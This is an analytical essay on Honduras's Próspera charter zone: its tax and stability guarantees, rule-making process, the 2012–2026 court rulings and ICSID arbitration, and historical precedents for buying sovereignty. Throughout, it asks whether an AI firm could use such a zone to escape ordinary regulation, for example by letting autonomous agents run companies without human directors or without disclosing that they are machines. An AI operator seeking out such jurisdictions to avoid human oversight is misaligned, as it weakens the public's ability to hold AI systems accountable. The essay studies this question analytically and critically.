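Honduras's Supreme Court formally created a separate court system for the zones in June 2021. If those courts do not work, the charter favours enforcing arbitration awards abroad. For this purpose, Próspera ZEDE's *PZ Arbitration Statute* (2026) defines a class of foreign courts in wealthy countries that have joined the New York Convention, the treaty under which states enforce such awards made in other states.

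An AI agent predicting a ruling in Próspera would often need to predict how this centre's arbitrators would decide. They may be entirely independent in practice, since former judges have reputations to protect. But if the agent worked for the promoter, it would be acting for the party that controls the company providing the tribunal.

### The tax cap and the stability guarantee

The organic law caps income tax at 12% for individuals and 16% for companies, and the charter lowers both to 10%. Próspera treats half of a person's income and a tenth of a company's revenue as taxable, so the effective rates are 5% of income and 1% of revenue. It also advertises a cap on total taxation of 7.5% of the zone's GDP, but that cap does not take effect until 2030 or until the zone has more than 50,000 residents, whichever comes later. The separate limits on each tax already apply.

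The promise of stable law is more unusual. Under the organic law, a zone keeps its old rules for at least ten years after the law is repealed, or longer if an investor's stability contract provides for it. The promoter signed such a contract in March 2021. The technical secretary, whom the promoter had nominated, signed for Honduras. The company argues that the organic law gave the technical secretary the power to sign and that CAMP had confirmed it.

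The contract guarantees the zone's legal framework to the promoter, its affiliates, and other investors and inhabitants. It runs until 15 January 2064, or for ten years after the last change to the organic law if that is later. Próspera's *Built to last* (2022) calls this a 50-year agreement, though 2064 was less than 43 years away when the parties signed. The date matches the fiftieth anniversary of a treaty in which Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors at least 50 years of stability. The promoter says this promise covers all investors in the zones. If Honduras breaks the contract, the promoter can claim its actual losses through ICSID arbitration or choose a fixed sum. The parties first set that sum at $45 million, then raised it in November 2021 to $150 million, which grows by 10% a year.

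Próspera does not promise its customers that the guarantee will hold, and its *Legal Stability Disclosure and Disclaimer* (2024) warns that anyone who relies on the zone's continued existence does so at their own risk.

According to Frazee's *Próspera Key Terms*, physical residents in good standing are also exempt from new Próspera rules that significantly reduce the rights in their residency agreements. An AI firm that settled in the zone while the rules were permissive might therefore be able to keep its rights after the council, or a later majority of residents, tightened the rules.

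### An AI firm asks for its own rules

Suppose an AI firm unconnected with the promoter wants to run autonomous agents from Roatán. Its draft rules would let agents manage companies without a human director. They would also drop the duty to disclose that a message comes from a machine and require record-keeping instead.

1. The firm applies for residency, undergoes a background check and signs an agreement of coexistence, a contract in which it consents to the zone's government. The council may leave the decision on admission to the General Service Provider, which can consider whether the firm can pay its taxes and fees and whether it would harm the "reputation and social harmony" of Próspera.
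2. The firm submits its draft to the technical secretary and the council. Either can refuse on the ground that the draft protects people less effectively than the rules of the benchmark countries. If those countries require disclosure, the firm has to show that keeping records works as well. A conflict with the charter, which guarantees residents' privacy among other rights, is another ground. Trustees may also just vote no, and the draft fails if four of the nine do not support it.
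3. CAMP receives the approved text and can reject it within 60 days if it is a statute, or 15 if it is a regulation. The organic law does not limit its reasons. If CAMP had stopped meeting, every text would pass.
4. An insurer may decline to cover the agents because it cannot estimate the losses, or may charge more than the firm can afford.
5. Once the agents are running, Honduran prosecutors can act if they commit or assist a crime, and anyone they injure can seek damages in arbitration.

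Several parties could therefore refuse an ordinary firm. If the promoter were the applicant, some of those parties would be on its own side. A company it formed would handle admission, and its four trustees would vote on the draft. Under the charter, owning shares in the promoter does not give a trustee a conflict of interest if the holding is disclosed or public. Even when there is a conflict, it can be resolved by showing that the decision is "commercially reasonable". The promoter might not be bound by the benchmark test for long, since the test appears to come from the zone's own statute, which six trustees could amend unless CAMP objected. The main outside checks would be CAMP, an insurer and at least one trustee chosen by landowners or residents. The technical secretary could also refuse, but five trustees can vote to suspend the secretary for any reason, subject to CAMP, and the promoter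 may nominate the deputy who takes over.

Próspera may not have adopted any rule specific to AI. A partial list of Próspera ZEDE's publications includes standards for financial custody and a statute on investment protection, but no title specific to AI. This is weak evidence, because the full code runs to more than 4,000 pages. A new regime for AI might resemble the one for finance. In 2022 the General Service Provider established a Roatán Financial Services Authority, which began issuing rules on financial technology and cryptocurrency. Its directors included a former head of Honduras's banking commission.

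### How far the promoter writes the law

Próspera describes itself as a supervised part of the Honduran state. Julien Chaisse, a legal expert the promoter engaged for its case, calls the zone's system "legal sophistication, not legal exception", because CAMP approved the charter and can reject rules and remove the technical secretary. Próspera's *Human rights protections in Prospera* adds that officials are trustees with enforceable duties to residents, who can sue them, and that officials cannot claim sovereign immunity in response.

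Critics focus on who holds the votes. *A Private Government in Honduras Moves Forward* accepts that CAMP can override local decisions, but argues that landowners' votes further weaken residents' representation, which was already only partial. A speaker in Öku-Büro's *Governance becomes a service that is provided by a private entity* objects more broadly that citizens no longer build their government together.

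The critics seem right about who drafts and passes the rules. In its own pleading, the promoter says it "developed an innovative regulatory framework" for Próspera and cites the length of the code as evidence of its efforts. Próspera is right that the promoter cannot legislate over CAMP's objection, but that limit only matters if CAMP is willing to object. The promoter also describes in the pleading how it worked closely with CAMP on the charter for months.

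On paper, the first premise nearly holds for civil and commercial law. It fails for criminal law, which the promoter cannot change without Congress. It also fails for an AI company that merely moves to Próspera, because it would have to persuade the promoter's trustees to change the rules. A wealthy principal that wanted to write the rules itself would have to found a similar zone or buy control of Próspera's promoter.

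## The legal disputes over Próspera, 2012 to 2026

Control over a zone's civil and commercial law is of little use to an AI operator if the host state can take it back within a year or two. The second premise therefore depends on how well a zone withstands a hostile government, and Honduras is the fullest test of that so far. The Honduran Supreme Court struck down one charter-city law in 2012, upheld the next in 2014, and struck that one down in 2024, two years after Congress repealed it. Próspera was still operating in late 2026, and its promoter was claiming more than a billion dollars from Honduras.

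### The first law and the four judges

The 2011 law that Romer inspired created Special Development Regions (REDs, from their Spanish initials). Congress had amended the constitution to allow them, but opponents argued that the amendment was itself unconstitutional because Article 374 forbids changes to the provisions on national territory and the form of government. In October 2012 the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber voted four to one against the REDs. Because the vote was not unanimous, the case went to the full court, which struck down the law by thirteen votes to two.

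Two months later, before dawn on 12 December 2012, Congress dismissed the four judges who had formed the chamber's majority. It cited a different ruling, in which they had blocked a law for purging the police. That reason is plausible, since the ruling was only weeks old. But the one judge who kept his seat had voted for the REDs, and many opponents of the zones believe Congress was clearing the way for a second attempt. In 2023 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that the dismissals had violated the judges' rights.

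In its second attempt, Honduras published the first of the new constitutional amendments on 24 January 2013, six weeks after the dismissals, and the organic law for the ZEDEs followed in September. A lawyer challenged the whole framework in January 2014, and the Supreme Court upheld it on 26 May, according to the ICSID tribunal hearing the promoter's case. Honduras Próspera Inc. counts at least three rulings in the zones' favour.

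Supporters argue that a ZEDE is a subdivision of Honduras, much like a municipality, and that a state exercises its sovereignty by creating one. Opponents reply that Honduras can't give a private company's project its own courts, finances and laws and still claim to govern the territory. The 2014 ruling settled the point in the supporters' favour for the time being. Critics give it little weight because Congress had just replaced most of the chamber, but investors could reasonably rely on it. The country's highest court had already approved the law Brimen and Delgado were using when they founded the promoter in 2017.

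### The 2022 repeal

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 on a platform that included abolishing the zones. In April 2022 Congress voted unanimously for two decrees:

- Decree 32 would have removed the zones from the constitution. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in two successive sessions of Congress, and the second vote never succeeded. Honduras's lawyers later told the ICSID tribunal that the decree had never taken effect.
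- Decree 33 repealed the organic law and every rule derived from it, with immediate effect. Castro signed it on 26 April.

The constitution therefore still provided for self-governing zones, but no statute defined how they should work. The two sides disagree about what this meant for a zone that already existed.

Próspera relies on the organic law's promise of at least ten more years under the old rules after a repeal. On this reading, the repeal stopped Honduras from creating new zones but could not affect Próspera until April 2032 at the earliest. The promoter claims 50 years under its stability contract and the treaty with Kuwait. The tribunal has summarised the contract as ending ten years after repeal if that date falls before 2064, which would also be 2032.

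Honduras denies that the stability contract binds it. A more general objection to Próspera's reading is that Decree 33 repealed the whole organic law, including the clause that promised ten more years, and one Congress cannot normally stop a later one from changing a statute. The promoter answers that its rights had already vested. Under the doctrine of acquired rights, a legislature may change the law for the future but may not take away what people already hold under the old law. Aldo Cosenza, a former appeals judge and the promoter's expert on Honduran law, says these rights are property, which the constitution protects against retroactive laws and against expropriation without compensation.

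The Castro government did not accept this argument, but it sent nobody to close the zone. The promoter, Honduras Próspera Inc., says the government refused repeated requests to clarify whether the zone was still legal. It alleges that officials instead made ordinary business harder: the tax authority stopped issuing tax numbers to companies formed in Próspera, the commercial registry refused documents mentioning transactions there, and some customs officers would not recognise the zone's own customs authority. The company also says that the zone's first technical secretary resigned after someone tried to assassinate him.

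### The claim under the trade treaty

The promoter turned to CAFTA-DR rather than challenge the decrees in a Honduran court. This trade agreement between the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic lets investors from one member state bring claims against another before a private tribunal. Honduras does not appear to have answered the two formal letters that the treaty requires before a claim. In December 2022 the promoter filed its case with ICSID, together with two affiliates (the company that develops its land and the Próspera Arbitration Center).

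As set out in the October 2025 memorial, the promoter's main pleading, the case rests on these claims:

- Honduras owed the investors "fair and equitable treatment". It had invited them in, approved their zone and promised stable law, so they could legitimately expect to run Próspera for at least 50 years. The repeal, the 2024 court ruling and years of official hostility broke that duty.
- Honduras promised to treat American investors no worse than investors from other countries. It therefore owed them the same stability that it had promised Kuwaitis.
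- If Honduras takes the position that the zone's legal rights no longer exist, it has expropriated the investment without paying for it.
- Honduras also broke the stability contract and Próspera's charter.

The promoter's expropriation claim is conditional, probably deliberately. The promoter maintains that Próspera's rights survive. Saying outright that Honduras had taken them would concede that the zone no longer legally exists, which could frighten off its remaining customers and investors. The conditional claim lets the promoter run the zone as a going concern and still demand compensation if a tribunal finds that it has no legal existence.

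Honduras began by contesting the arbitration forum. It chose none of the three arbitrators, as the promoter appointed one and ICSID's secretary-general appointed the other two. On 19 February 2024, three weeks after the tribunal formed, Honduras filed a proposal for disqualification, which ICSID rejected. On 24 February, Honduras gave notice that it was leaving the ICSID Convention, the treaty that established the arbitration centre. The withdrawal took effect on 25 August (ICSID, 2024). According to the Institute for Policy Studies' *Honduran and International Allies Issue Statement Denouncing Honduras Return to ICSID*, the government was responding to a growing number of multimillion-dollar claims by foreign companies. Leaving did not end Próspera's case, because a state that withdraws remains bound by any earlier consent to arbitration.

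### The Supreme Court strikes down the zones

In July 2021, before the repeal of the organic law, the rector of the National Autonomous University of Honduras filed the challenge that finally succeeded. A majority of the Constitutional Chamber found the framework void in February 2024, but the judges were not unanimous, so the case again went to the full court. On 20 September 2024 the court declared both the organic law and the constitutional provisions behind it unconstitutional, reportedly by eight votes to seven. The official gazette published the judgment on 25 November. According to *Próspera* (Pineda, 2026), a hostile editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, the court reasoned that the zones' autonomy damaged essential parts of the country's territorial organisation, justice system and economy.

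The judgment went further than the repeal because the court gave it effect *ex tunc* ("from then"). A law that is void *ex tunc* counts as never having been valid, whereas courts often strike down a law only for the future, so that anything people did under it stays valid. This undermines Próspera's best argument against the repeal, which is the organic law's promise of ten more years. If that law was never valid, then the promise, CAMP's approval of the charter and the technical secretary's power to sign a stability contract were never valid either.

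The promoter objects to the ruling because, it says, the Castro government packed the court and a member of the president's extended family presided over it. It argues that Castro's allies lacked the votes to amend the constitution, so they got the same result from friendly judges. It also notes that, by the court's own account, no Honduran court had ever applied a ruling of this kind retroactively. Its main argument is again about acquired rights. People invested for ten years under a law that the same court had upheld, and the promoter argues that a later finding of invalidity cannot erase what they acquired in good faith. The obvious reply is that nobody can acquire rights from a law that was void from the start, especially if it gave away something the constitution says the state may never give away.

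Each side can accuse the other of winning only after politicians had changed the judges. Congress had replaced most of the chamber that ruled in 2014, and the members of the court that ruled in 2024 took office under Castro. These changes make no formal difference inside Honduras. Honduras's lawyers told the tribunal that the 2024 judgment was final and could not be appealed.

The court said little about the zones that already existed. According to Honduras Próspera Inc., only a tiny part of a very long judgment dealt with existing investors, and there the judges claimed to protect investors' rights while also denying them. The company calls the passage nonsensical and says the judges confused private businesses in a zone with the zone itself, which is a public body. On a more charitable reading, the court may have meant that investors keep their land, buildings and ordinary contracts but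 lose the right to live and trade under the zone's own law. That would be a heavy loss for an AI operator even if it kept its servers, because the zone's law was its reason for putting them there.

Two years after the court issued the judgment, Gabriela Castellanos, director of Honduras's National Anti-Corruption Council, still called it a starting point, with matters left to resolve. Ortega (2026), in *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para resolver situación de las Zede*, reports that she wanted the parties to settle those matters through talks.

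### The tribunal rejects Honduras's first defence

In the arbitration, Honduras first argued that the promoter should have gone to the Honduran courts before bringing an international claim. International law traditionally expects this of foreigners, under a rule known as the exhaustion of local remedies. Under the ICSID Convention, the rule applies only if a state insists on it. Honduras said it had done so when it ratified the convention in 1988, and that the promoter had ignored the condition.

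The condition Honduras relied on was easy to miss because the 1988 decree reprinted the whole convention and put the condition between the last article and the signatures. Honduras had never notified ICSID of it and had not raised it in any of four earlier ICSID cases. On 26 February 2025, the tribunal nevertheless found that the condition was probably valid, but rejected Honduras's objection for two other reasons.

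The tribunal relied partly on a clause in CAFTA-DR that lawyers call a "no-U-turn" provision. Before starting arbitration, an investor must give up any right to begin or continue proceedings in local courts over the same measure. The tribunal reasoned that Honduras could not also require investors to finish proceedings in those courts first. The trade agreement prevailed over that requirement because it came later and ranks above an ordinary law.

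The other reason was that going to court would have been pointless. The only remedy Honduras had suggested was a constitutional challenge in the Supreme Court, which had since endorsed the repeal and declared the entire framework void. That ruling, which removed Próspera's legal basis in Honduras, therefore helped its promoter continue the treaty claim.

*A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now*, a commentary on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, accepts the result but doubts the argument from the no-U-turn clause. CAFTA-DR gives an investor three years to start arbitration. An investor could spend part of that time in local courts and waive the rest of the proceedings only if the deadline was near. The Honduran courts reached a final decision on the repeal in less than three years.

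The argument that going to court was pointless is also weaker if judged as of December 2022, when the promoter filed its claim. Honduras said the tribunal should use that date. On the promoter's own account, the Supreme Court had upheld the zones three times by then, and Castro's allies packed it afterwards, so a challenge in 2022 might have had a real chance. The tribunal avoided this problem by holding that it could consider everything known at the date of its own decision. It added that the rector's case was already pending in 2022 and would have produced the same outcome.

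Honduras would have gained little by winning, because the promoter might have been able to file again under a different set of arbitration rules that CAFTA-DR also allows, if it still had time. Honduras conceded that the condition did not apply under those rules. The tribunal did not decide whether Honduras had broken the treaty, and it expressly left open whether the stability contract binds the state.

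### How much money is at stake

The promoter's current claim is closer to the figure of about $1.6 billion in some 2026 legal coverage than to the almost $11 billion that press accounts usually give. The larger figure comes from the promoter's original filing in 2022, which claimed about $10.775 billion. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) gives this as $10.7 billion, and IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) as $10.8 billion.

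In the October 2025 memorial, the promoter's valuers put the "intrinsic value" of its business plan at $10.6 billion on average, assuming that the plan had worked out as expected. The promoter states that this "is not what Claimants are seeking". The same valuers estimate the loss that Honduras caused at $1.63 billion. Valuers calculate such a loss by subtracting what an investment is worth now from what it would have been worth without the state's measures. The lower sum presumably allows for the risk that the plan would have failed anyway, and for whatever the zone is still worth. The promoter also asks for $1 million in moral damages for vilification and intimidation, plus interest and costs.

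A claim of $1.63 billion is still serious for a country as poor as Honduras, but reports that use the older number overstate the present demand more than sixfold. They also tend to leave out that this sum is the promoter's third choice. It would most like to settle and go on building Próspera with the government. If that fails, it wants the tribunal to order Honduras to recognise the zone's rights for the full period of guaranteed stability, stop interfering, and pay for losses up to that point. It asks for the $1.63 billion only in place of such an order. Even if the tribunal ordered restitution, the treaty would let Honduras pay instead.

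### A friendlier government

Nasry Asfura became president in late January 2026. His conservative National Party had been in power when Honduras first created the zones. On 6 March he signed the ICSID Convention again, but ICSID (2026) noted that Honduras would become a member only on ratification. Honduras ratified the convention on 17 July, and it took effect for the country on 16 August, according to a later notice from ICSID (2026), although many reports date the return to March.

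The government presented the return as a way to give investors legal security, and LatinNews' *In brief* (2026) describes it as the fulfilment of a promise. A group of 55 Honduran and foreign organisations condemned it as a threat to national sovereignty and to the state's ability to act in the public interest. The return made little direct difference to Próspera's case, which had continued throughout Honduras's absence. Honduras could also win at ICSID. In October 2026 it defeated a separate claim by JLL Capital, an investor in financial services, and avoided paying $460 million, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *Honduras obtiene fallo favorable en Ciadi y evita pagar US$460 millones* (2026).

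Also in March 2026, the Próspera tribunal refused to split the case into separate phases, so it would hear the remaining arguments together. States often ask for a split so that a tribunal rules on its own jurisdiction first. A ruling for Honduras on jurisdiction would have ended the case before the tribunal decided whether Honduras had broken the treaty or what the zone was worth.

The government soon warmed to the zone itself as well. On 17 July, the day Honduras ratified the convention, Economic Development Secretary Eddy Ordóñez signed an agreement with Jorge Colindres, Próspera's technical secretary. According to Pineda, the agreement recognises the zone as an intermediary that can deal with international investors and manage their projects. He complains that Próspera will in effect represent the country in economic matters, and says it will promote investment in energy, tourism, property,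 the creative industries and data centres, including at Satuyé, the zone's site in the mainland city of La Ceiba. He considers this the land of the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people, and says nobody consulted them.

The agreement probably helps Próspera more in practice than in law. A ministry cannot restore a statute that Congress has repealed or overrule the Supreme Court, and a role in attracting investors does not include the power to make laws. Still, a minister signed a document with the head of a zone that, according to the court, had never validly existed. That will probably reassure investors who wonder whether the government means to close Próspera.

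### The civil prosecutor and the charge of treason

The truce lasted about two months, until Próspera swore in Alberto Hernández Franks as its "civil prosecutor" in September 2026. The old organic law provided for zone prosecutors, but prosecution is a power that host states guard closely.

The Procuraduría General de la República objected. This office represents Honduras in lawsuits and is defending it against the promoter's claim. Its head, Dagoberto Aspra, at first considered talks with Próspera. By 18 September he was considering legal action but thought an understanding might still be possible, according to Lopez (2026), in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*. Three days later Aspra confirmed that his office had filed a criminal complaint accusing both Hernández Franks and Colindres of treason and usurping public functions.

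The complaint rests on the 2024 judgment. Aspra argues that the court declared the zones' legal framework unconstitutional from its origin, so no act or appointment made under it is valid in Honduras (Quintero, 2026, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*). He promised to send prosecutors the judgment, along with social media posts, public statements and other evidence about the swearing-in and the powers claimed for the post.

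If every appointment under the framework is void, Próspera may not have a prosecutor, but Colindres is not a technical secretary either, and the economy ministry signed its July agreement with a man who held no public office. Within ten weeks, one part of the Honduran state had treated him as an official partner and another had accused him of treason for acting as an official.

Próspera replied on 22 September by proposing a round table with Aspra's office and other public bodies, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). A week later Flores (2026), in *Próspera*, another Radio Progreso editorial, cited the zone as proof that Honduran law punishes only the weak. The Ministerio Público, the separate public prosecution service, decides whether to prosecute, and it does not appear to have announced a decision by early December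 2026. There is also no public sign that the round table has met.

Aspra also said in September that the arbitrators would travel to Roatán and La Ceiba in October to see what the promoter had built. It is unclear whether they went. The visit would mainly help them judge how much the promoter had actually invested, and so how large any award should be. The tribunal does not appear to have issued a final award by early December. The 2024 judgment still stood, Próspera was still open, and people were still protesting the July agreement in late November.

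### Survival without a settled legal basis

Próspera operated for a little over four years, from December 2017 until the repeal in April 2022, under a law whose validity the government accepted. It has operated for more than four and a half years since, including over two years after the Supreme Court declared that law void from the start.

The change of government in 2026 helped, but it can't fully explain why the zone kept operating. Castro's government opposed the zone for almost four years, and for the last sixteen months it had a final judgment on its side. Yet the promoter concedes in its own memorial that Honduras "still stops short of forcing Claimants or Próspera ZEDE to stop operating". The pending claim may have been one reason. Sending in the police would have given the promoter a much clearer case of expropriation, while leaving the zone alone did the government little harm.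 If so, the treaty protected the zone before any tribunal had ruled on the claim. A promoter from a country with no such treaty with Honduras could not have counted on this protection.

Próspera's survival has been expensive. Its promoter had raised $166 million and says it was on course to invest half a billion dollars by 2025. It blames the repeal for driving away investment and customers, but it is claiming damages for those losses and so has an interest in making them look large. The general claim is still believable, because few lenders would want to finance a big data centre on land where the governing law might be void. An AI operator that only needed an office, a company registration and some rented servers would be much less exposed to this risk.

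The second premise therefore holds in a limited sense. A zone whose promoter had a treaty claim outlasted a hostile president, a repeal and a defeat in the country's highest court, and nine years is a long time at the present pace of AI development. No one disputes that people still live and companies still do business there under rules they have agreed to follow, but it is disputed whether those rules are law. The promoter says they still are, the Supreme Court has said they never were, and the current government has acted at different times as if each were right. An AI agent told to obey the law in force on Roatán would therefore have to decide whether the zone's rules count as law.

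## What it means to buy sovereignty, and what the buyer gets

Purchasable sovereignty means that someone can acquire the power to make law over a territory by payment or investment. Próspera's promoter spent heavily on such a power, which one Honduran Congress granted and another repealed. People sometimes describe deals like this as buying a country. Most of what states sell to foreigners does not include the power to make law. A shipowner who flies Panama's flag pays to use Panamanian law but has no say in it, and a rancher who owns a million acres cannot make laws for that land.

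### Four things a buyer might get

States most often sell the use of their existing law. A ship is subject to the law of the state whose flag it flies, and some states register ships whose owners have no other connection with them. According to Offramp's *Ocean Governance*, Panama, the Marshall Islands and Liberia had 42% of the world's fleet on their registers at the end of 2016. Delaware does something similar for companies, and for years has charged limited liability companies a flat $300 a year, even those that do no business there. St Kitts and Nevis sells citizenship, and since 2023 has asked for a contribution of at least $250,000. An AI company could look among such offers for a country with few rules on AI, but it would have to accept that country's law as it stood.

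A delegated power to make rules is much rarer, and Próspera is the clearest case. Honduras set no price for it beyond a 12% share of the zone's tax revenue. The promoter, Honduras Próspera Inc., says it has invested more than $166.3 million, but that sum also paid for land and buildings. The power formally belongs to the zone rather than the promoter, but in practice the two can be hard to tell apart. When The Intercept asked the company for comment in 2024 for *Honduras Ratchets Up Battle With Crypto-Libertarian Investors, Rejects World Bank Court*, Jorge Colindres replied. His email signature listed him as both technical secretary of the zone and manager of the General Service Provider, the promoter's affiliate.

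A buyer can also try to influence the host's own legislature. The political economist Ronen Palan describes in *History of tax havens* how this worked in New Jersey in the 1880s. The state needed money, and a New York corporate lawyer named Dill persuaded the governor to raise it through a franchise tax on companies with their headquarters there. Permissive company law then brought the companies in. New York lawyers also helped draft Delaware's imitation of the New Jersey law in 1898. In the 1920s lawyers and bankers from Zurich advised Liechtenstein and the poorer Swiss cantons of Zug and Glarus on rewriting their laws. The companies in New Jersey paid for their law every year through the tax, but they had no guarantee that it would last. In 1913 Governor Woodrow Wilson signed much stricter laws, and many companies moved to Delaware.

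Influencing a country's legislature might suit an AI operator better than a zone would. It produces an ordinary statute, which a court is unlikely to void for giving away national territory. But the statute would apply to the whole country, so voters would live with its effects and could punish the politicians who passed it. The operator would also have to win over the legislature again for each amendment.

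Private buyers have hardly ever been able to buy original statehood, a law-making power that comes from no other state. States have sold territory, but to other states. The United States paid Russia $7.2 million for Alaska in 1867 and Denmark $25 million for what are now the US Virgin Islands in 1917. A company that bought an island would still need recognition from other states, which the seller cannot sell. Those states have little reason to grant it, because it would encourage similar deals on their own territory. Since 1945 international law has also given a territory's people a say in its status, which a private sale would ignore. James Brooke, an English adventurer, came about as close as anyone to acquiring statehood privately. The Sultan of Brunei made him rajah of Sarawak in 1841, largely in return for helping to put down a rebellion, and his family ruled there until 1946.

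### States that trade on their right to make law

Palan gives the main theory of why states sell their law. He describes a tax haven as a state, or a territory with nearly the autonomy of one, that uses its right to make laws to attract foreign customers. The customers do not have to move, because they can locate a transaction in the haven for legal purposes while the real activity happens elsewhere.

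In *Tax Havens and the Commercialization of State Sovereignty* (2002), Palan traces tax havens to early attempts by lawyers and policymakers to fit separate national legal systems to a rapidly integrating world market, rather than to the high taxes of the post-war decades. In 1929, a British court held that a company registered in London owed no British tax because it did nothing in Britain. In 1957, the Bank of England seems to have accepted that loans London banks arranged between foreigners did not count as British business for regulatory purposes. No other country regulated those loans either, since they took place in London. Together with Swiss bank secrecy, these two decisions made an offshore economy possible, though neither was part of a plan to build one.

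In *The Offshore World*, Palan calls the result a new market in sovereignty and thinks it undermines the legitimacy of the nation-state. The sellers are often very small states. He cites an estimate by the economists Dharmapala and Hines that a country with under a million people has a 24% to 63% chance of becoming a tax haven. In their research, the higher figure applies to better-governed countries, which makes sense because buyers want a seller that will keep its word.

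Competition among states keeps the price low. Palan quotes the political scientist Jason Sharman on Pacific islands that copied each other's laws and then competed for business that often yielded "only the thinnest of margins". A company that wanted permissive AI law might therefore get it cheaply if several small states competed to offer it. A zone like Próspera goes further than the tax havens Palan describes. A tax haven's government writes the law, often with advice from its customers, and sells the use of it, while Honduras also let the zone write much of its own law.

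### A market in territory

In *A Market for Sovereign Control*, the law professors Joseph Blocher and Mitu Gulati (2017) argue that international law should make it easier to move borders where this would improve people's lives. Many regions, they say, are in the wrong country, meaning that their people believe they would be safer, happier and richer under another government. Voting and emigrating are imperfect remedies, and the people who most need them often have neither. Blocher and Gulati suggest that a state's right to keep its territory might depend on governing it well. Their title alludes to the market for corporate control, the theory that managers run a company better if they fear a takeover.

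Blocher and Gulati's *Transferable Sovereignty* (2020) discusses the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his personal possession from 1885. His agents used extreme violence to make people collect rubber. Foreign pressure forced him to sell the colony in 1908 to Belgium, which took over its debts and agreed to pay him 50 million francs. Blocher and Gulati point out that an economic transaction ended the abuse, and ask whether oppressed regions should have a right to leave, perhaps at a price, before matters get that bad. The Congo is also the nearest modern example of one man owning a state. Leopold got it because the great powers recognised his claim and lost it when he could no longer hold off their criticism, and nobody consulted the Congolese either time.

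Coyle, in *Friendly and Hostile Deals in the Market for Sovereign Control* (2017), replies that even friendly deals, in which every affected party consents, face serious obstacles. Weidemaier, in *A (Very Thin) Market for Sovereign Control* (2017), doubts that there would be much of a market. If only one neighbour wants a region, the threat of losing it will not do much to discipline a bad government. Weidemaier also sees a resemblance, surely unintended, to Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, in which states license sovereignty over small pockets of territory like fast-food franchises.

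Company-run zones are more like the novel than like Blocher and Gulati's proposal. Their case for moving borders depends on the wishes of the people who live in the region, and the new government would be another state. A promoter usually starts on nearly empty land, as Próspera did, so there is hardly anyone to ask. Blocher and Gulati's argument does not justify selling lawmaking power to an AI company.

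### Companies that governed

The chartered companies are an older and more worrying precedent. Elizabeth I gave the East India Company a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600, and later charters allowed it to raise troops and make war. In 1765, after the company had beaten his forces and their allies, the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year in return, which may be the clearest price ever put on a delegated power to govern. It stopped paying in the early 1770s, when the emperor could no longer force it to.

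The East India Company bought very little of its sovereignty in the ordinary sense. It had an army, which grew to about 260,000 men by 1803, and no Indian ruler could repeal its powers by decree. A modern charter city promoter has guards at most. The British government gradually took the company's powers away. Parliament began to supervise it in 1773, gave ministers control over its political decisions in 1784, ended its trade in 1833 and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858, after a rebellion across northern India.

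The 1833 Act guaranteed the East India Company's shareholders a dividend of 10.5% a year, charged to the revenues of India. They kept receiving it after the company stopped governing India in 1858, and in 1874 the government redeemed their stock at twice its face value. The shareholders therefore received full compensation, and Indian taxpayers paid for it.

### The obsolescing bargain

A promoter without an army has to rely on the host state's promises, which tend to weaken with time. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon called this problem the obsolescing bargain. Before a company builds a mine, it can go elsewhere, so the government offers low taxes and a long lease. Once the mine is built, the company cannot move it, and the government has much less to lose by changing the terms. The risk has passed and the terms now look too generous, so the government raises the taxes or takes over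 the mine.

A mining company that loses its tax break still has ore to sell, but most of the value of a zone promoter's business depends on the host's law. Valuers working for Próspera's promoter estimate that its business would have been worth $1.69 billion if Honduras had kept its promises. They value its land and buildings without the zone's law at $65.4 million, about 4% as much. Both figures come from the promoter's side, which has an interest in a wide gap between them. Even the land may be hard to sell, because it left the national property register when it joined the zone, and Honduras has made no arrangements for putting it back.

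Unlike a promoter, an AI operator that rents its servers and keeps copies of its software abroad can leave within days, so the host country cannot gain leverage by threatening its investment. But such an operator also gives the host little reason to protect the zone. A data centre would bring the country more jobs and tax revenue, but would be much harder to move.

The governments Vernon described turned against investors mainly because they could get a better deal. Honduras had a more political reason. A promoter can lose its zone at an election even if it has kept all its promises. According to *Honduras* (2026), published by Tercera Información, a left-wing Spanish outlet that opposes the zones, they were a central issue in the 2021 and 2025 election campaigns.

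### Whether arbitration protects the bargain

The standard reply to Vernon is that investment treaties solve his problem. A state that has agreed in advance to arbitration must pay for breaking its promises, so it will break fewer of them. Honduras is some evidence for this, since Castro's government never closed Próspera and the treaty claim may be part of the reason.

But the treaty did not stop the repeal. One reason may be that a later government would bear any cost. Honduran presidents serve four years, and the promoter's claim was still undecided in December 2026, almost eleven months after Castro left office. A claimant may also lose, as JLL Capital did against Honduras, or win and wait years for the money. The mining company Crystallex won about $1.2 billion from Venezuela in 2016, and nine years later was still trying to collect the full sum through a US court.

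More important for someone who wants to make rules, the trade treaty's remedy is money. A tribunal can order a state to restore property, but the state may pay instead, and in practice no tribunal can make a legislature pass a law. Honduras shows that a state can accept investment arbitration without giving its zones legal force. In *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, Cruz (2026) reported in September that the country had rejoined ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre for investment disputes, but that its special zones remained legally void.

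An investor can sometimes trade a damages award for the project it was denied. The promoter's pleading cites Tethyan, a company whose planned copper and gold mine Pakistan blocked. In 2019 a tribunal awarded Tethyan $4.087 billion in damages. Pakistan could not easily pay, and in 2022, more than ten years after the original refusal, it settled by letting one of Tethyan's two owners develop the mine on new terms. Honduras would find it harder to restore a zone than Pakistan did to allow the mine, because the Honduran Supreme Court has held that the constitution does not allow such zones.

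### How long a zone might last

A rough calculation can separate what an award does for a buyer from what delay and deterrence do. It uses these assumptions:

- The buyer sinks $200 million into a zone.
- In any year there is a 10% chance that the host repeals the zone's law. Honduras lost two such laws between 2011 and 2022, which would suggest nearly 20%, while Dubai's financial centre has lasted more than two decades.
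- After a repeal, the zone keeps operating under its own rules for four years before the authorities stop it. Próspera has already managed longer.
- The buyer has a 40% chance of winning an award and collecting it. The award is $300 million including interest, and the money arrives eight years after the repeal.
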